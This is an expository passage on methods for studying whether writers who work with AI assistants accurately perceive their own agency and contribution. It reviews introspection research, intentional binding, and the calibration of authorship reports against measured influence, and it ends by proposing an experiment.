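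Interviews with writers are part of the evidence that people can feel in control while an AI sets the direction. In a replay-cued interview, a writer works without interruption, then watches a recording of the session with the interviewer, who can pause it at a particular sentence. The recording helps her remember details, but it can also lead her to guess. If she sees herself pause for four seconds, she may conclude that she was weighing the argument when she was thinking about something unrelated.

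The most detailed method is the micro-phenomenological interview, which grew out of the "elicitation interview" that Pierre Vermersch developed in France. The interviewer brings the person back to one moment by asking what they could see and hear. Signs that this is working include slower speech, use of the present tense and an unfocused gaze. The interviewer then goes through the moment repeatedly in finer detail, asking how things happened but never why, because "why" invites people to justify themselves. Questions such as "What happens after this?" are meant to direct attention without supplying an answer.

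It is hard to ask people about an experience without influencing their answers. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) includes a transcript in which a student describes choosing the more attractive of two photographed faces. At first he reports having said to himself that the second woman would need something special to compete with the first. When the interviewer asks whether he said this in his head, he takes it back and says it was a reflex, without words. The question may have helped him remove an embellishment, or he may have given way because the interviewer seemed doubtful. Later the interviewer asks whether he sees only the forehead and hair or also something around them. After twelve seconds of silence, he describes the background and the light. He may have remembered them, but the question had already suggested that there might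 be something there.

### Can people report how they decided?

All of these methods assume that people have something accurate to report. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people explain themselves by using general theories about what usually causes what to pick a likely reason. An explanation can still be correct, but only because the real cause happened to be noticeable and plausible.

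Their best-known example is a fake consumer survey in a shopping mall, which PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts. Passers-by compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's examples is closer to the writer's situation. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), people wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the researchers behind several similar studies how closely participants' reports had matched their behaviour. Three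 could still supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

On this account, the writer could probably name the sentence about the shopkeepers as an influence, because an argument is a plausible cause of an opinion. She would be less likely to mention that the assistant made its proposals whenever she paused, even if the timing affected her more than the argument did.

The article became famous, but *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that no experimental research programme had carried on its work. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the person a photograph and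 asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the experimenter had used a card trick to secretly swap in the photograph the person had rejected.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned only later, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but how alike the two women looked made no difference. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

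Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had chosen, apparently without noticing that it was no longer in front of them. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those that did just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

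Invented explanations in the experiment sounded the same as ordinary ones, so a listener cannot recognise an accurate explanation by its confidence or detail. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which this similarity makes ordinary explanations suspect too. The experiment does not establish this, because an accurate explanation can sound just like an invented one. In interviews about AI, a fluent and specific account of why someone accepted a suggestion can easily seem convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

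### The test of guided interviews

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that participants had failed to notice the swaps because nobody had helped them recall the moment of choosing. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the same photographs as a later version of the original study. Each student again faced three swaps. After two of them, the experimenter returned the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. After the other swap, the student left the photograph face down during an elicitation interview of 17 to 45 minutes, then turned it over.

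| When students detected the swap | Guided interview | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| At the end, with immediate and clear identification | 9 | 4 |
| At the end, with less certain signs | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |
| Total trials | 25 | 48 |

Detection was therefore 80% with the guided interview and 33% without it. This is striking because the students had gone much longer without seeing the face. But the 80% includes people who spoke up only at the end, some after the experimenter had revealed the trick. The less certain cases could include someone who said they had noticed nothing and then picked out the right photograph. If only immediate detections count, the rates are 32% with the interview and 10% without it, based on just 13 detections in all.

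The interviewer had also performed the swap, so knew the photograph was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by arguing that the original experiment worked the same way and that the transcripts could be checked for hints about the faces. But an interviewer who knows about the swap might still press harder for memories without hinting at anything.

A more serious problem is that every guided interview followed a swap, so the experiment cannot show how often the same questioning would make people reject a photograph they really had chosen. People do make that kind of mistake in other circumstances. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them.

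The guided reports were much richer, averaging 2,900 words against 208. Students described zooming in on a mouth, laying one remembered face over another like tracing paper, or imagining how a woman would react if they said hello. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that these descriptions are reliable because the students who gave them could usually detect the swap. But by the researchers' own analysis, students detected the swap because the interviewer kept asking them to recall the faces, while the detail came from the number of questions. Recognising the right face shows only that a student remembers it, so it can't confirm that she zoomed in on its mouth. As a better check on such claims, the researchers suggest comparing people's descriptions with recordings of their eye movements.

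A description can also be accurate even if the person failed to detect the swap. The students who missed it after a guided interview had mostly compared the feelings the two faces gave them, not the faces' features. Someone who chose a face because it seemed friendly could remember that feeling accurately but remember the nose only vaguely.

### Two ways of being wrong

Much of the dispute comes from confusing mistakes about what caused a decision with mistakes about what making it was like. A shopper who says she chose the stockings for their softness is wrong about the cause if their position decided her choice. She may still be right that she felt the fabric, liked it and experienced that as her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Showing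 that people miss the causes does not show that they are wrong about the process as they experienced it. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, similarly accept that first-person reports may be flawed as complete and objective accounts of mental activity, but deny that this rules out more modest uses.

People can also be wrong about the experience. The student who first reported a sentence in his head and then withdrew it cannot have been right both times. Such mistakes are harder to catch because there is no second photograph to compare with the report. Petitmengin and colleagues treat consistency as a sign that a description is genuine. This is reasonable up to a point, but people can also repeat a mistaken story until it becomes consistent.

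In choice blindness, by contrast, the person is mistaken about what they chose. This is the easiest kind of mistake to correct in AI-assisted writing, because the log records which proposals the writer accepted, including any she remembers rejecting.

Her remark that every decision was hers could mean two things, which the sceptics conflate. She may mean that she experienced herself as deciding each time a proposal appeared. She is the best witness available to that, and a careful interview soon afterwards could make her account more precise. But if she means that she would have reached the same conclusion without the assistant, she is making a causal claim, which asking about her experience cannot settle. Even her memory of what she used to think may be unreliable. Bem and McConnell's participants reported their new opinions as their old ones, so a researcher who wants to know whether she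 changed her mind that afternoon should ask for her opinion before she starts to write.

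## Inferring the experience of agency from time perception

People's accounts of how they decided can be unreliable, so some psychologists instead ask them when they pressed a key and when they heard a tone. People usually place the press and the tone closer together in time than they were, an error called temporal binding. Many researchers use the size of this error as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) point out in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* that people who only report times are less likely to guess the experiment's purpose and adjust their answers. Asking about times also avoids the question "Did you do that?", which, as Haggard observes, is strange when nobody else could have done it.

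### The clock experiment

In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. Psychologists call this the Libet clock, after Benjamin Libet, who used it to study when people become aware of intending to move. Participants pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds (ms) later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of trials, when they heard the tone. In control blocks, they pressed the key without causing a tone, or heard a tone without pressing the key.

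Compared with the control blocks, when a press caused a tone, participants judged that the press happened 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier. The interval between them therefore seemed 61 ms shorter, a reduction of about a quarter. In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch, and the tone followed after the same delay. Participants then judged the twitch and the tone to be 58 ms further apart. When the magnet only made a click, the reported times hardly changed. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects, and called this intentional binding.

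In a second experiment, 12 students judged only the time of the tone. When the delay was always 250 ms, they placed the tone 97 ms earlier than in the control block. The shift fell to 35 ms with a delay of 450 ms, and to 11 ms with a delay of 650 ms. When the three delays came in random order, the shift at 250 ms was only 32 ms. A predictable delay could therefore make the shift three times as large, even though the key press, the tone and the delay itself were the same.

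### Calculating a score

Suppose the writer accepts an assistant's suggestions in a laboratory while a clock hand turns on her screen, and a click sounds 250 ms after each key press. On average, she judges the press to be 40 ms later than it was and the click 10 ms earlier, so the interval seems to last 200 ms. Binding may not account for exactly this 50 ms difference, because she also makes errors in the control blocks, where the press and the click occur separately.

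| | Error when the press causes the click | Error when each occurs alone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 40 ms late | 35 ms late | 5 ms later |
| Click | 10 ms early | 5 ms early | 5 ms earlier |

Her binding score is therefore 10 ms. The other 40 ms come from how she reads a moving clock hand and would be there even if she had caused nothing.

Researchers need many trials to calculate a binding score, so they cannot calculate one for a single decision, such as the writer's acceptance of the sentence about the shopkeepers. In the original experiment, participants' errors in judging when the presses and the resulting tones occurred typically varied by 57 to 71 ms from trial to trial. This variation was larger than either shift, so participants completed 40 trials per block.

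Two other procedures do not use the clock. In interval estimation, people state how many milliseconds passed between the action and its effect. In interval reproduction, they hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. The control condition is usually an interval between two events that they did not cause, such as two tones from a computer. These procedures cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect shifted, and they may not measure the same thing as the clock. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a finding by Siebertz and Jansen that people's scores on the clock and on interval estimation are uncorrelated.

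### Sensory attenuation

A second indirect measure uses intensity instead of time. People tend to perceive the predictable effects of their own actions as weaker than the same events from another source, which is a common explanation of why it is hard to tickle yourself. To measure this sensory attenuation, Dewey and Knoblich had people press a key to produce a tone, then listen to a second tone and say which was louder. The computer adjusted the volume of the second tone until people chose each one about half the time. If the two tones seem equal only when the second is quieter, the person is hearing their own tone as softer than it is. In the control condition, the computer started the first tone.

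Haggard points out that if the brain cancels out the effects it predicts, as the theory behind this measure holds, it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. People do experience the results of their actions; for example, someone who makes a soufflé wants to taste it.

### The argument from binding to felt agency

The case for using binding as a measure of experience has two premises and a conclusion:

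1. Voluntary action shortens the perceived interval between an action and its effect.
2. The amount of shortening varies with how much agency people feel.
3. So the shortening measures felt agency.

Researchers have applied this reasoning to tasks that people share with computers and to ordinary input devices. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people triggered a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm. Binding was stronger for the tap, which they took to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

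The conclusion does not follow from the two premises if other things also shorten the interval. Heart rate rises with fear, for example, but it also rises with exercise, so a fast heart rate alone does not show that someone is afraid.

### Binding without intention

The most important rival explanation is causality. In the original experiment, the key press caused the tone, but the twitch did not, since the apparatus produced both the twitch and the tone. The two movements therefore differed in causing the tone as well as in being voluntary, a problem Buehner raised in *Awareness of voluntary and involuntary causal actions and their outcomes*. A person whose hand jerks for no reason may perceive the jerk and the tone as further apart in time because they seem unrelated. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that this kind of causal reasoning explains the reversed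 effect better than intention does.

Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, tested whether a machine could produce binding too. In two experiments, with 46 and 40 volunteers, people pressed a button when they expected a light to flash. The flash came a fixed time after one of three events: they pressed another button, a machine pressed that button, or a different light flashed without causing anything. People expected the flash earlier when a button press had caused it, with no significant difference between their own presses and the machine's. In the first experiment, they responded 27 ms early after their own press, 36 ms early after the machine's press, and 6 ms late after the other light. Buehner concluded that intentional action is one kind of cause, and that any cause can produce binding. However, participants predicted the flash rather than judging when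 it had happened, so this may not be the effect that Haggard and colleagues measured.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, stayed closer to the original task. Participants in a virtual-reality headset estimated the time between a button press and a tone. They either pressed a virtual button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it while their own hand stayed still, or saw the button go down by itself. While watching the hand, they also felt a vibration on their own finger. Binding was equally strong whether they pressed the button or watched the hand do it, and weaker when the button moved by itself. A blog post by one of the team, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), acknowledges that people who only watched also lacked the sensation of their own hand moving. The equal binding is more surprising given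 that both this sensation and the intention to act were missing.

Wiesing and Zimmermann tried to repeat this result in three experiments, each with 26 people. The table gives the average estimates in milliseconds.

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each interval repeated in a block | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| 2. Intervals in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
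| 3. Random order, with recordings of each person's own hand | 378 | 410 | 411 |

The true intervals averaged 467 ms, so people underestimated them in every condition. Only the differences within each row are relevant to binding. In all three experiments, people gave the shortest estimates when they pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that Suzuki and colleagues missed this difference because people's estimates drift towards the average of the intervals they hear. But repeating each interval in a block did not significantly reduce the drift, so the explanation is unconfirmed. They tentatively suggest that less precise hand tracking may have affected the earlier study.

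They conclude that binding comes from intention, not causality. Their results support a narrower claim, that acting adds to binding. A button press came before the tone in all three conditions, so people always saw a possible cause, and the experiments could not show what happens without one. Pressing a button differs from watching a hand in both movement and intention.

The wider literature also suggests that both matter. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency*, combined 75 published studies that used the clock. The more voluntary the action, the more people shifted the times they reported for both the action and its outcome. The shift for the outcome, which was the larger of the two, also depended on the delay, how pleasant the outcome was, and whether people saw, heard or felt it. Haggard cites another meta-analysis, which found binding when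 people watched someone else act, though significantly less than when they acted themselves. Some researchers doubt that intention plays any part. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments mixed up intention with other causes of the shortening.

The first premise is probably true, but a shortened interval does not prove that an action was voluntary. If a designer replaced an app's harsh beep with a pleasant chime, binding scores could change even though users had no more control than before.

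### Does binding follow felt agency?

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from situations where one would expect felt agency to change. Haggard cites a study in which binding was weaker when people acted under coercion, and another that linked part of the effect to having a choice between actions. These findings fit the premise, but they support it only if people also felt less agency when coerced or given no choice. Researchers need separate evidence of that, because inferring it from the binding scores would be circular.

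In some direct comparisons, however, binding did not match reported agency. People in Suzuki and colleagues' study reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand, although binding was the same. The failed replication weakens this example. Dewey and Knoblich describe another, a study by Obhi and Hall (2011) in which one person started a movement and a second person's hand passively followed. Both people showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported a sense of agency.

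Dewey and Knoblich's own experiment is a broader test because 78 people completed both indirect measures and also gave ratings. In the timing task, they pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 ms later, and reproduced the interval. They rated from 1 to 9 how confident they felt that their key presses had produced the tones, and did the same after the loudness task. As a group, participants showed clear binding, but only those who had done the timing task first showed sensory attenuation.

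| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Binding and sensory attenuation | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Binding and ratings in the timing task | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Sensory attenuation and ratings in the loudness task | 0.17 |
| Binding at one delay and binding at another | 0.41 to 0.72 |

Only the correlations between binding scores at different delays were statistically significant. People who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others, so the scores were not just noise. But they barely predicted how confident a person was of having caused the tones. A correlation of 0.17 means that one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

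Dewey and Knoblich planned the experiment to detect correlations of 0.3 or more, so it could have missed weaker ones. They note that participants had little reason to doubt that they had caused the tones, and that the clock might have given a different result. They also compared people with each other. Two people who feel equally in control may get different scores because they perceive time differently, even if each person's score rises and falls with their own sense of agency.

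A defender of binding could reply that binding reflects the feeling of agency, whereas ratings express a judgement, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree. Moore and colleagues' finding that binding and expectations moved in different directions fits this view. But if ratings cannot count against binding, they cannot support it either, and then it is hard to see how anyone could check the second premise. The reply also does not explain why binding and sensory attenuation, which should both reflect the feeling, were not significantly correlated.

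### Binding scores as evidence

Participants in a binding study judge time by reading a clock, naming a number or holding down a key, and the researcher infers their experience of agency from the error in their response. This probably makes a binding score less affected than a rating by people's wish to appear in charge. But the score is evidence of their experience only if one accepts a contested theory about why the error occurs.

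How to interpret the arm-tapping experiment depends on that theory. Limerick and colleagues suggest that the extra sensation from the tapped arm may have strengthened people's sense of agency, but it may also just have given them better information about when the tap happened. Suzuki and colleagues argue that anyone who relates binding to agency should show an effect larger than causality alone would produce. With a writing assistant, researchers could keep the key, delay and sound the same, vary only whether people choose a suggestion or have to accept it, and ask for a rating as well.

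Even a reliable measure of this kind would capture only a small part of the writer's experience that afternoon. Limerick and colleagues recommend binding for studying human-computer interaction because many actions on a computer take less than a second, but they doubt that it suits much longer tasks. Haggard notes that a person can organise a trip overseas by clicking a button on a travel website, and that few experiments have examined how control over the click relates to control over the trip. The writer could show strong binding every time she pressed the key to accept a sentence and still feel that she wasn't directing the argument.

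### Combining brain signals with reports

Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, objects that existing measures reduce agency to brief motor tasks. They cannot distinguish someone who lightly edits a chatbot's essay from someone who asks the chatbot for ideas and writes the essay alone. Hila proposes to measure "feelings of agency" by combining brain rhythms with first-person reports. The term is broader here than in the two-step account because Hila deliberately merges the unreflective feeling of agency with the considered judgement about it.

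| Part | Brain signals | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| Affective engagement (positive emotional involvement) | The ratio of alpha to beta waves, and the difference in alpha waves between the left and right frontal areas | Emotional involvement, deep engagement, novelty |
| Volitional attention (sustained, deliberate attention) | Coordination between theta and gamma waves in two frontal regions | Ownership, authorship, intended actions |

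Hila did not test the proposal, but predicted the results of a virtual reality experiment, without participants or data. The planned comparison would also be hard to interpret, because people's brain signals would probably differ between the two tasks even if they felt equally in charge. In the "high-agency" task, they generate ideas, talk and take different perspectives, while in the "low-agency" task they recognise things and barely move.

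The proposal has the advantage of covering whole activities, not just single key presses. But neither engagement nor attention is specific to agency. People can be absorbed in a thriller without controlling anything, or bored while filling in a tax return over which they have full control. The writer might score highly on both parts because she was enjoying her work, even if the assistant had supplied the argument.

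Hila expects the brain signals to correspond to what people report. If they did, researchers could follow a person's experience without interrupting the work, which neither thinking aloud nor sampling allows. But the proposal gives researchers no way to decide which to believe if the signals and the reports disagree.

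## Comparing reports with measured influence

To check the writer's claim that every decision was hers, researchers need to measure both what she reports and what she contributed, then compare the two. Calibration is how well a person's report of their contribution matches the measured contribution. A report can be wrong on average, or it can fail to change when the contribution changes, and a study can detect one fault but miss the other.

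### Constant error and tracking

Suppose three people each work with an assistant in five sessions, and each person's measured share of the influence is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in those sessions. After each session, they report their own estimate of their share on the same scale. The gap for a session is the report minus the measured share, and a person's constant error is the average of their five gaps. Tracking is how far the reports rise and fall with the measured share. It is expressed as a slope, which is the change in the report per unit change in the measured share.

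| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Constant error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | | |
| Ada's reports | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Ben's reports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo's reports | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ada overstates her contribution in every session, but she always knows in which sessions she contributed more. Ben is right on average but cannot tell the session where he contributed most from the one where he contributed least. Cleo's reports correlate perfectly with the measure and have no constant error, but she overstates her share when it is small and understates it when it is large, an error that shows up only in the slope.

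The average size of the gap, regardless of its direction, is 0.4 for Ada and 0.12 for Ben. Using this as a single overall score would make Ben seem much better calibrated, although his reports give no information about any particular session. Whether Ada's fault or Ben's matters more depends on the purpose. A company comparing how much influence two assistants leave people could rely on Ada's reports, because she would rank the assistants correctly. A teacher checking whether a student did most of the work could not rely on reports like Ada's, since she reports 0.6 for a session in which she contributed 0.2.

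### The common-scale problem

Constant error makes sense only if the report and the measure use the same scale, and in practice they rarely do. Suppose the writer rates her control over the piece at 70 out of 100. If researchers credit her with all but the 30% of sentences that the assistant wrote word for word, her rating looks exactly right. If they credit her only with the 47% that did not begin as the assistant's proposals, the same rating looks 23 points too high. Neither result shows whether her rating is accurate, because control and share of text are different quantities. Someone who plans an article in detail and rejects many drafts might type 30% of it and have good reason to rate their control at 70.

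The top of the scale is uncertain too, because people who work without AI do not always claim all of their work as their own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT for a programming task called 44.6% of their submitted code their own, on average, compared with 80.8% for people without AI. Half of the group without AI claimed sole authorship, while most of the others wanted to acknowledge Google. The 36-point difference between the groups is therefore a better guide to how AI changes such reports than the difference between 44.6% and 100%.

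Reports are easier to compare with measured influence when they concern something researchers can also count. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) asked students what share of the code and what share of the ideas they attributed to themselves and to an AI agent, and also collected their recorded prompts. Code is fairly easy to count, but counting ideas requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. Answers on a slider are harder to match to a count. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) used a slider from "Me" to "AI" to ask who took the lead in writing. The midpoint presumably means that neither did, but a mark three quarters of the way along doesn't correspond to any particular number of sentences or decisions.

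Researchers can test whether reports track measured influence even when the two use different scales, because a correlation is the same whether people answer in percentages or in points from 1 to 7. But without a common scale, they can't tell whether the reports are too high. Rescaling both sets of figures to have the same average doesn't help, because it removes the difference they are looking for.

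### An experiment with factory inspectors

Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments to test whether people's reports track their measured influence. They measured influence with their responsibility score, the proportion of the uncertainty about a person's choices that remains once the system's advice is known. Students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. The student accepted or rejected it and learned at once whether the decision was correct. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

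In the first experiment, half of the 60 students saw lengths that overlapped heavily, which made them poor inspectors, and half saw lengths that were easier to tell apart. Everyone judged 100 items with each of two systems. The accurate system flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of good ones, and the weak system flagged 69% and 31%. In the second experiment, 30 poor inspectors used two versions of the accurate system: the original and a more cautious one that flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

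The researchers calculated a theoretical score for an inspector who makes the best possible use of the rectangle and the system together. They calculated a measured score from what students did. For the subjective score, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with three statements about their reliance on the system, for example that they had relied on it more than on their own ability. Higher scores in the last column mean that students reported contributing more themselves.

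| Inspectors | System | Theoretical | Measured | Reported (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, reports correlated with measured responsibility at 0.943. Their correlation with the theoretical scores, calculated from the same averages, is about 0.98. Both correlations count against a general illusion of control, in which people feel in charge whatever the machine does. The poor inspectors' reports, for example, dropped from 4.3 to 2.5 when the inspectors moved from the weak system to the accurate one.

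Douer and Meyer found an exception among poor inspectors with the accurate system. The best strategy would have given them a responsibility score of 12%, but they scored 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. In the first experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the square. The mismatch is between what they did and what they should have done, though it is easy to mistake for an illusion of control. Their reports and measured scores were both the lowest in the table, so there is no sign that they claimed influence they lacked.

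Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately, but the evidence supports only the claim that their ratings rose and fell with their measured contribution. Both sets of scores were rescaled before they were compared, and nobody can say whether a 2.5 on an agreement scale is too high for a measured share of 46%. Each figure is also an average over 30 students, so individual students could have been badly wrong in both directions without changing it much.

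Students may also have based their reports on how good they thought the system was. When the researchers analysed what connected the experimental conditions to the reports, students' opinion of the system mattered more than their measured responsibility. In the second experiment, this opinion accounted for about three quarters of the effect that the researchers could trace through other measurements. A student may have applied a general theory of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described, reasoning that the system was good, so her own contribution must have been small. The theory was right here, because students did rely more on the better system, but it would mislead someone who ignored an excellent system. Some of the connection between the opinions and the reports may be an artefact, since students rated the system and their reliance on it in the same questionnaire.

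The task was also unusually favourable to accurate reports, because the students received feedback after every decision and were told to compare the two systems' performance and contribution. The writer's choices don't turn out to be right or wrong in this way, and nobody asked her to track how much the assistant was contributing.

### Judging oneself and judging someone else

The same students rated how far "a human remains responsible" when aided by each system. In the first experiment, poor inspectors with the accurate system rated this 4.3 on average and their own contribution 2.5. They may have given others more credit than themselves, but they may also have read the statement as being about duty, since an inspector remains responsible for the inspection even if the system does most of the inspecting. After rescaling, the two sets of ratings followed almost the same pattern.

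Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared how people judge their own responsibility with how observers judge it. They paired an "actor", who made decisions with the help of an automated system, with an "observer", who only watched. The pairs worked with two systems of different ability. Actors and observers mostly agreed about how capable the system and the actor were, and about the actor's share of responsibility. But actors tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations, and observers took too little account of the system's abilities when they judged the actor's share.

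Douer and Meyer warn that a manager may therefore blame an operator who was right to trust the system. The result is also a reason for caution about checking a person's report against a bystander's opinion. If a supervisor says that an operator made most of the decisions and the operator disagrees, the supervisor may be wrong. An operator may also report a smaller contribution just after a failure than after a success, even if she did the same thing both times.

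### Authorship calibration

Treuillier and Lalanne (2026), in *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution*, study authorship calibration, which they define as users' awareness of their actual authorship. They examine it in CoAuthor, a collection of recorded writing sessions with GPT-3, an early large language model. Calibration varied widely between users. Those who relied heavily on the AI tended to misjudge their authorship, while those who used it less were more accurate. Treuillier and Lalanne take this as a sign that AI can obscure people's perception of what they contributed.

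How much the finding shows depends on what counts as actual authorship. *CoAuthor* (2022) provides both text logs and survey answers. Writers produced 72.6% of the text themselves on average and accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they saw, so they look independent by text share but compliant by acceptance rate. *CoAuthor* warns that text share misses borrowed ideas. Writers were also told to collaborate with the AI, so they may have used it heavily partly because they were following instructions.

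One survey item, "I feel like the story/essay is mine", asks about ownership, not about how much the writer contributed. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found that people disowned work when they had merely approved the AI's suggestions, but kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work or rewritten it. Some felt strong ownership of things they could not have made without AI. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help with writing supportive messages, the order of the contributions seemed to matter more than their proportion. One participant felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a response first and then had the AI strengthen it, while another felt like an editor of the AI's work. Someone who wrote 40% of an essay may therefore say that it feels like hers without having misjudged how much she wrote.

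Heavy users could also appear to misjudge their authorship more than light users do, even if both groups perceive it equally clearly. If everyone reported a share of 0.8 whatever they did, a light user who wrote 0.85 of the text would be wrong by only 0.05 and a heavy user who wrote 0.5 would be wrong by 0.3, though neither report depended on what the person wrote. Ruling this out would require checking whether each person's reports track their contribution from session to session, which is possible with CoAuthor's 1,445 sessions from 63 writers. It also matters whether heavy users claim too much or too little, since "misjudge" covers both.

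There is some evidence that writers' reports of authorship and control reflect how much of the text came from the chatbot. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot. They measured how much of the chatbot's wording and content ended up in the essay, leaving out anything the writer had supplied first, and asked people how much they felt like the author and how much they felt in control. During the task, 83 people lost confidence in their ability to do it alone. They used more of the chatbot's text than the 171 whose confidence held steady, and reported less authorship and less control. Another 33 people lost confidence and then regained it. They also reported less control than the steady group, but their essays did not contain significantly more of the chatbot's text.

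The reports and the text agreed in the largest comparison but not in one of the smaller ones. Park and colleagues did not calculate a calibration score for each person and sorted people by self-rated confidence. A person who has just lost confidence might give lower ratings for everything, including control, whatever the chatbot contributed.

### Measuring both sides in the same people

A better study would measure influence by experiment and ask the same people about it in the same units. Researchers could have several hundred people write six short pieces each, on local questions such as whether to close a main street to cars. Each session would go as follows:

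1. The writer gives her opinion on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour).
2. The software decides at random whether she works alone or with an assistant, which side the assistant favours, and whether few, half or all of its proposals favour that side.
3. The software also decides at random which points the assistant raises, so that some writers see a proposal about shopkeepers and others don't.
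4. She answers questions about the session as soon as she finishes, before she sees any log or score.
5. Readers who don't know how the assistant was set up place the finished piece on the same scale from 0 to 100 and note which points it makes.

Researchers can randomly assign an assistant's opinion in a large experiment. In *Co-writing With Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied 1,506 people, some of whom wrote with an assistant configured to produce arguments that social media is either good or bad for society.

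The questions in the fourth step would each have a counterpart, except for the last.

| Question to the writer | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|
| "How many of the forty sentences did the assistant write?" | The number in the log |
| "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that you would have mentioned shopkeepers if the assistant hadn't?" | The percentage who mentioned them without seeing the proposal |
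| "Where would your piece stand, from 0 to 100, if the assistant had favoured the other side?" | The average position of pieces for which it did |
| "How much control did you have over the direction of the piece, from 0 to 100?" | Nothing on the same scale, so only tracking |

Researchers have to ask the second question of everyone who saw the proposal about shopkeepers, including those who rejected it. Chance decided who saw it, so this whole group is comparable to the people who never did. But the people in it who accepted the proposal may have been more interested in shopkeepers to begin with.

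Suppose that pieces written with the two opposing assistants end up 4 points apart when few proposals lean to one side, 12 points apart when half do, and 20 points apart when all do. Writers' answers to the third question imply differences of 3, 4 and 5 points. On average, they understate the assistant's influence by 8 points, a constant error in a meaningful unit. Their estimates rise by only about an eighth of a point for each point of real difference. The control ratings might fall by a similar amount or not at all, and the sessions without an assistant would show what each person means by full control.

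The measured influence is an average, so a writer who estimates no difference could be right if she is harder to sway than most. Researchers can still say that a group's estimates are too low overall, and check whether each writer's estimates rise in sessions where the assistant sways people more.

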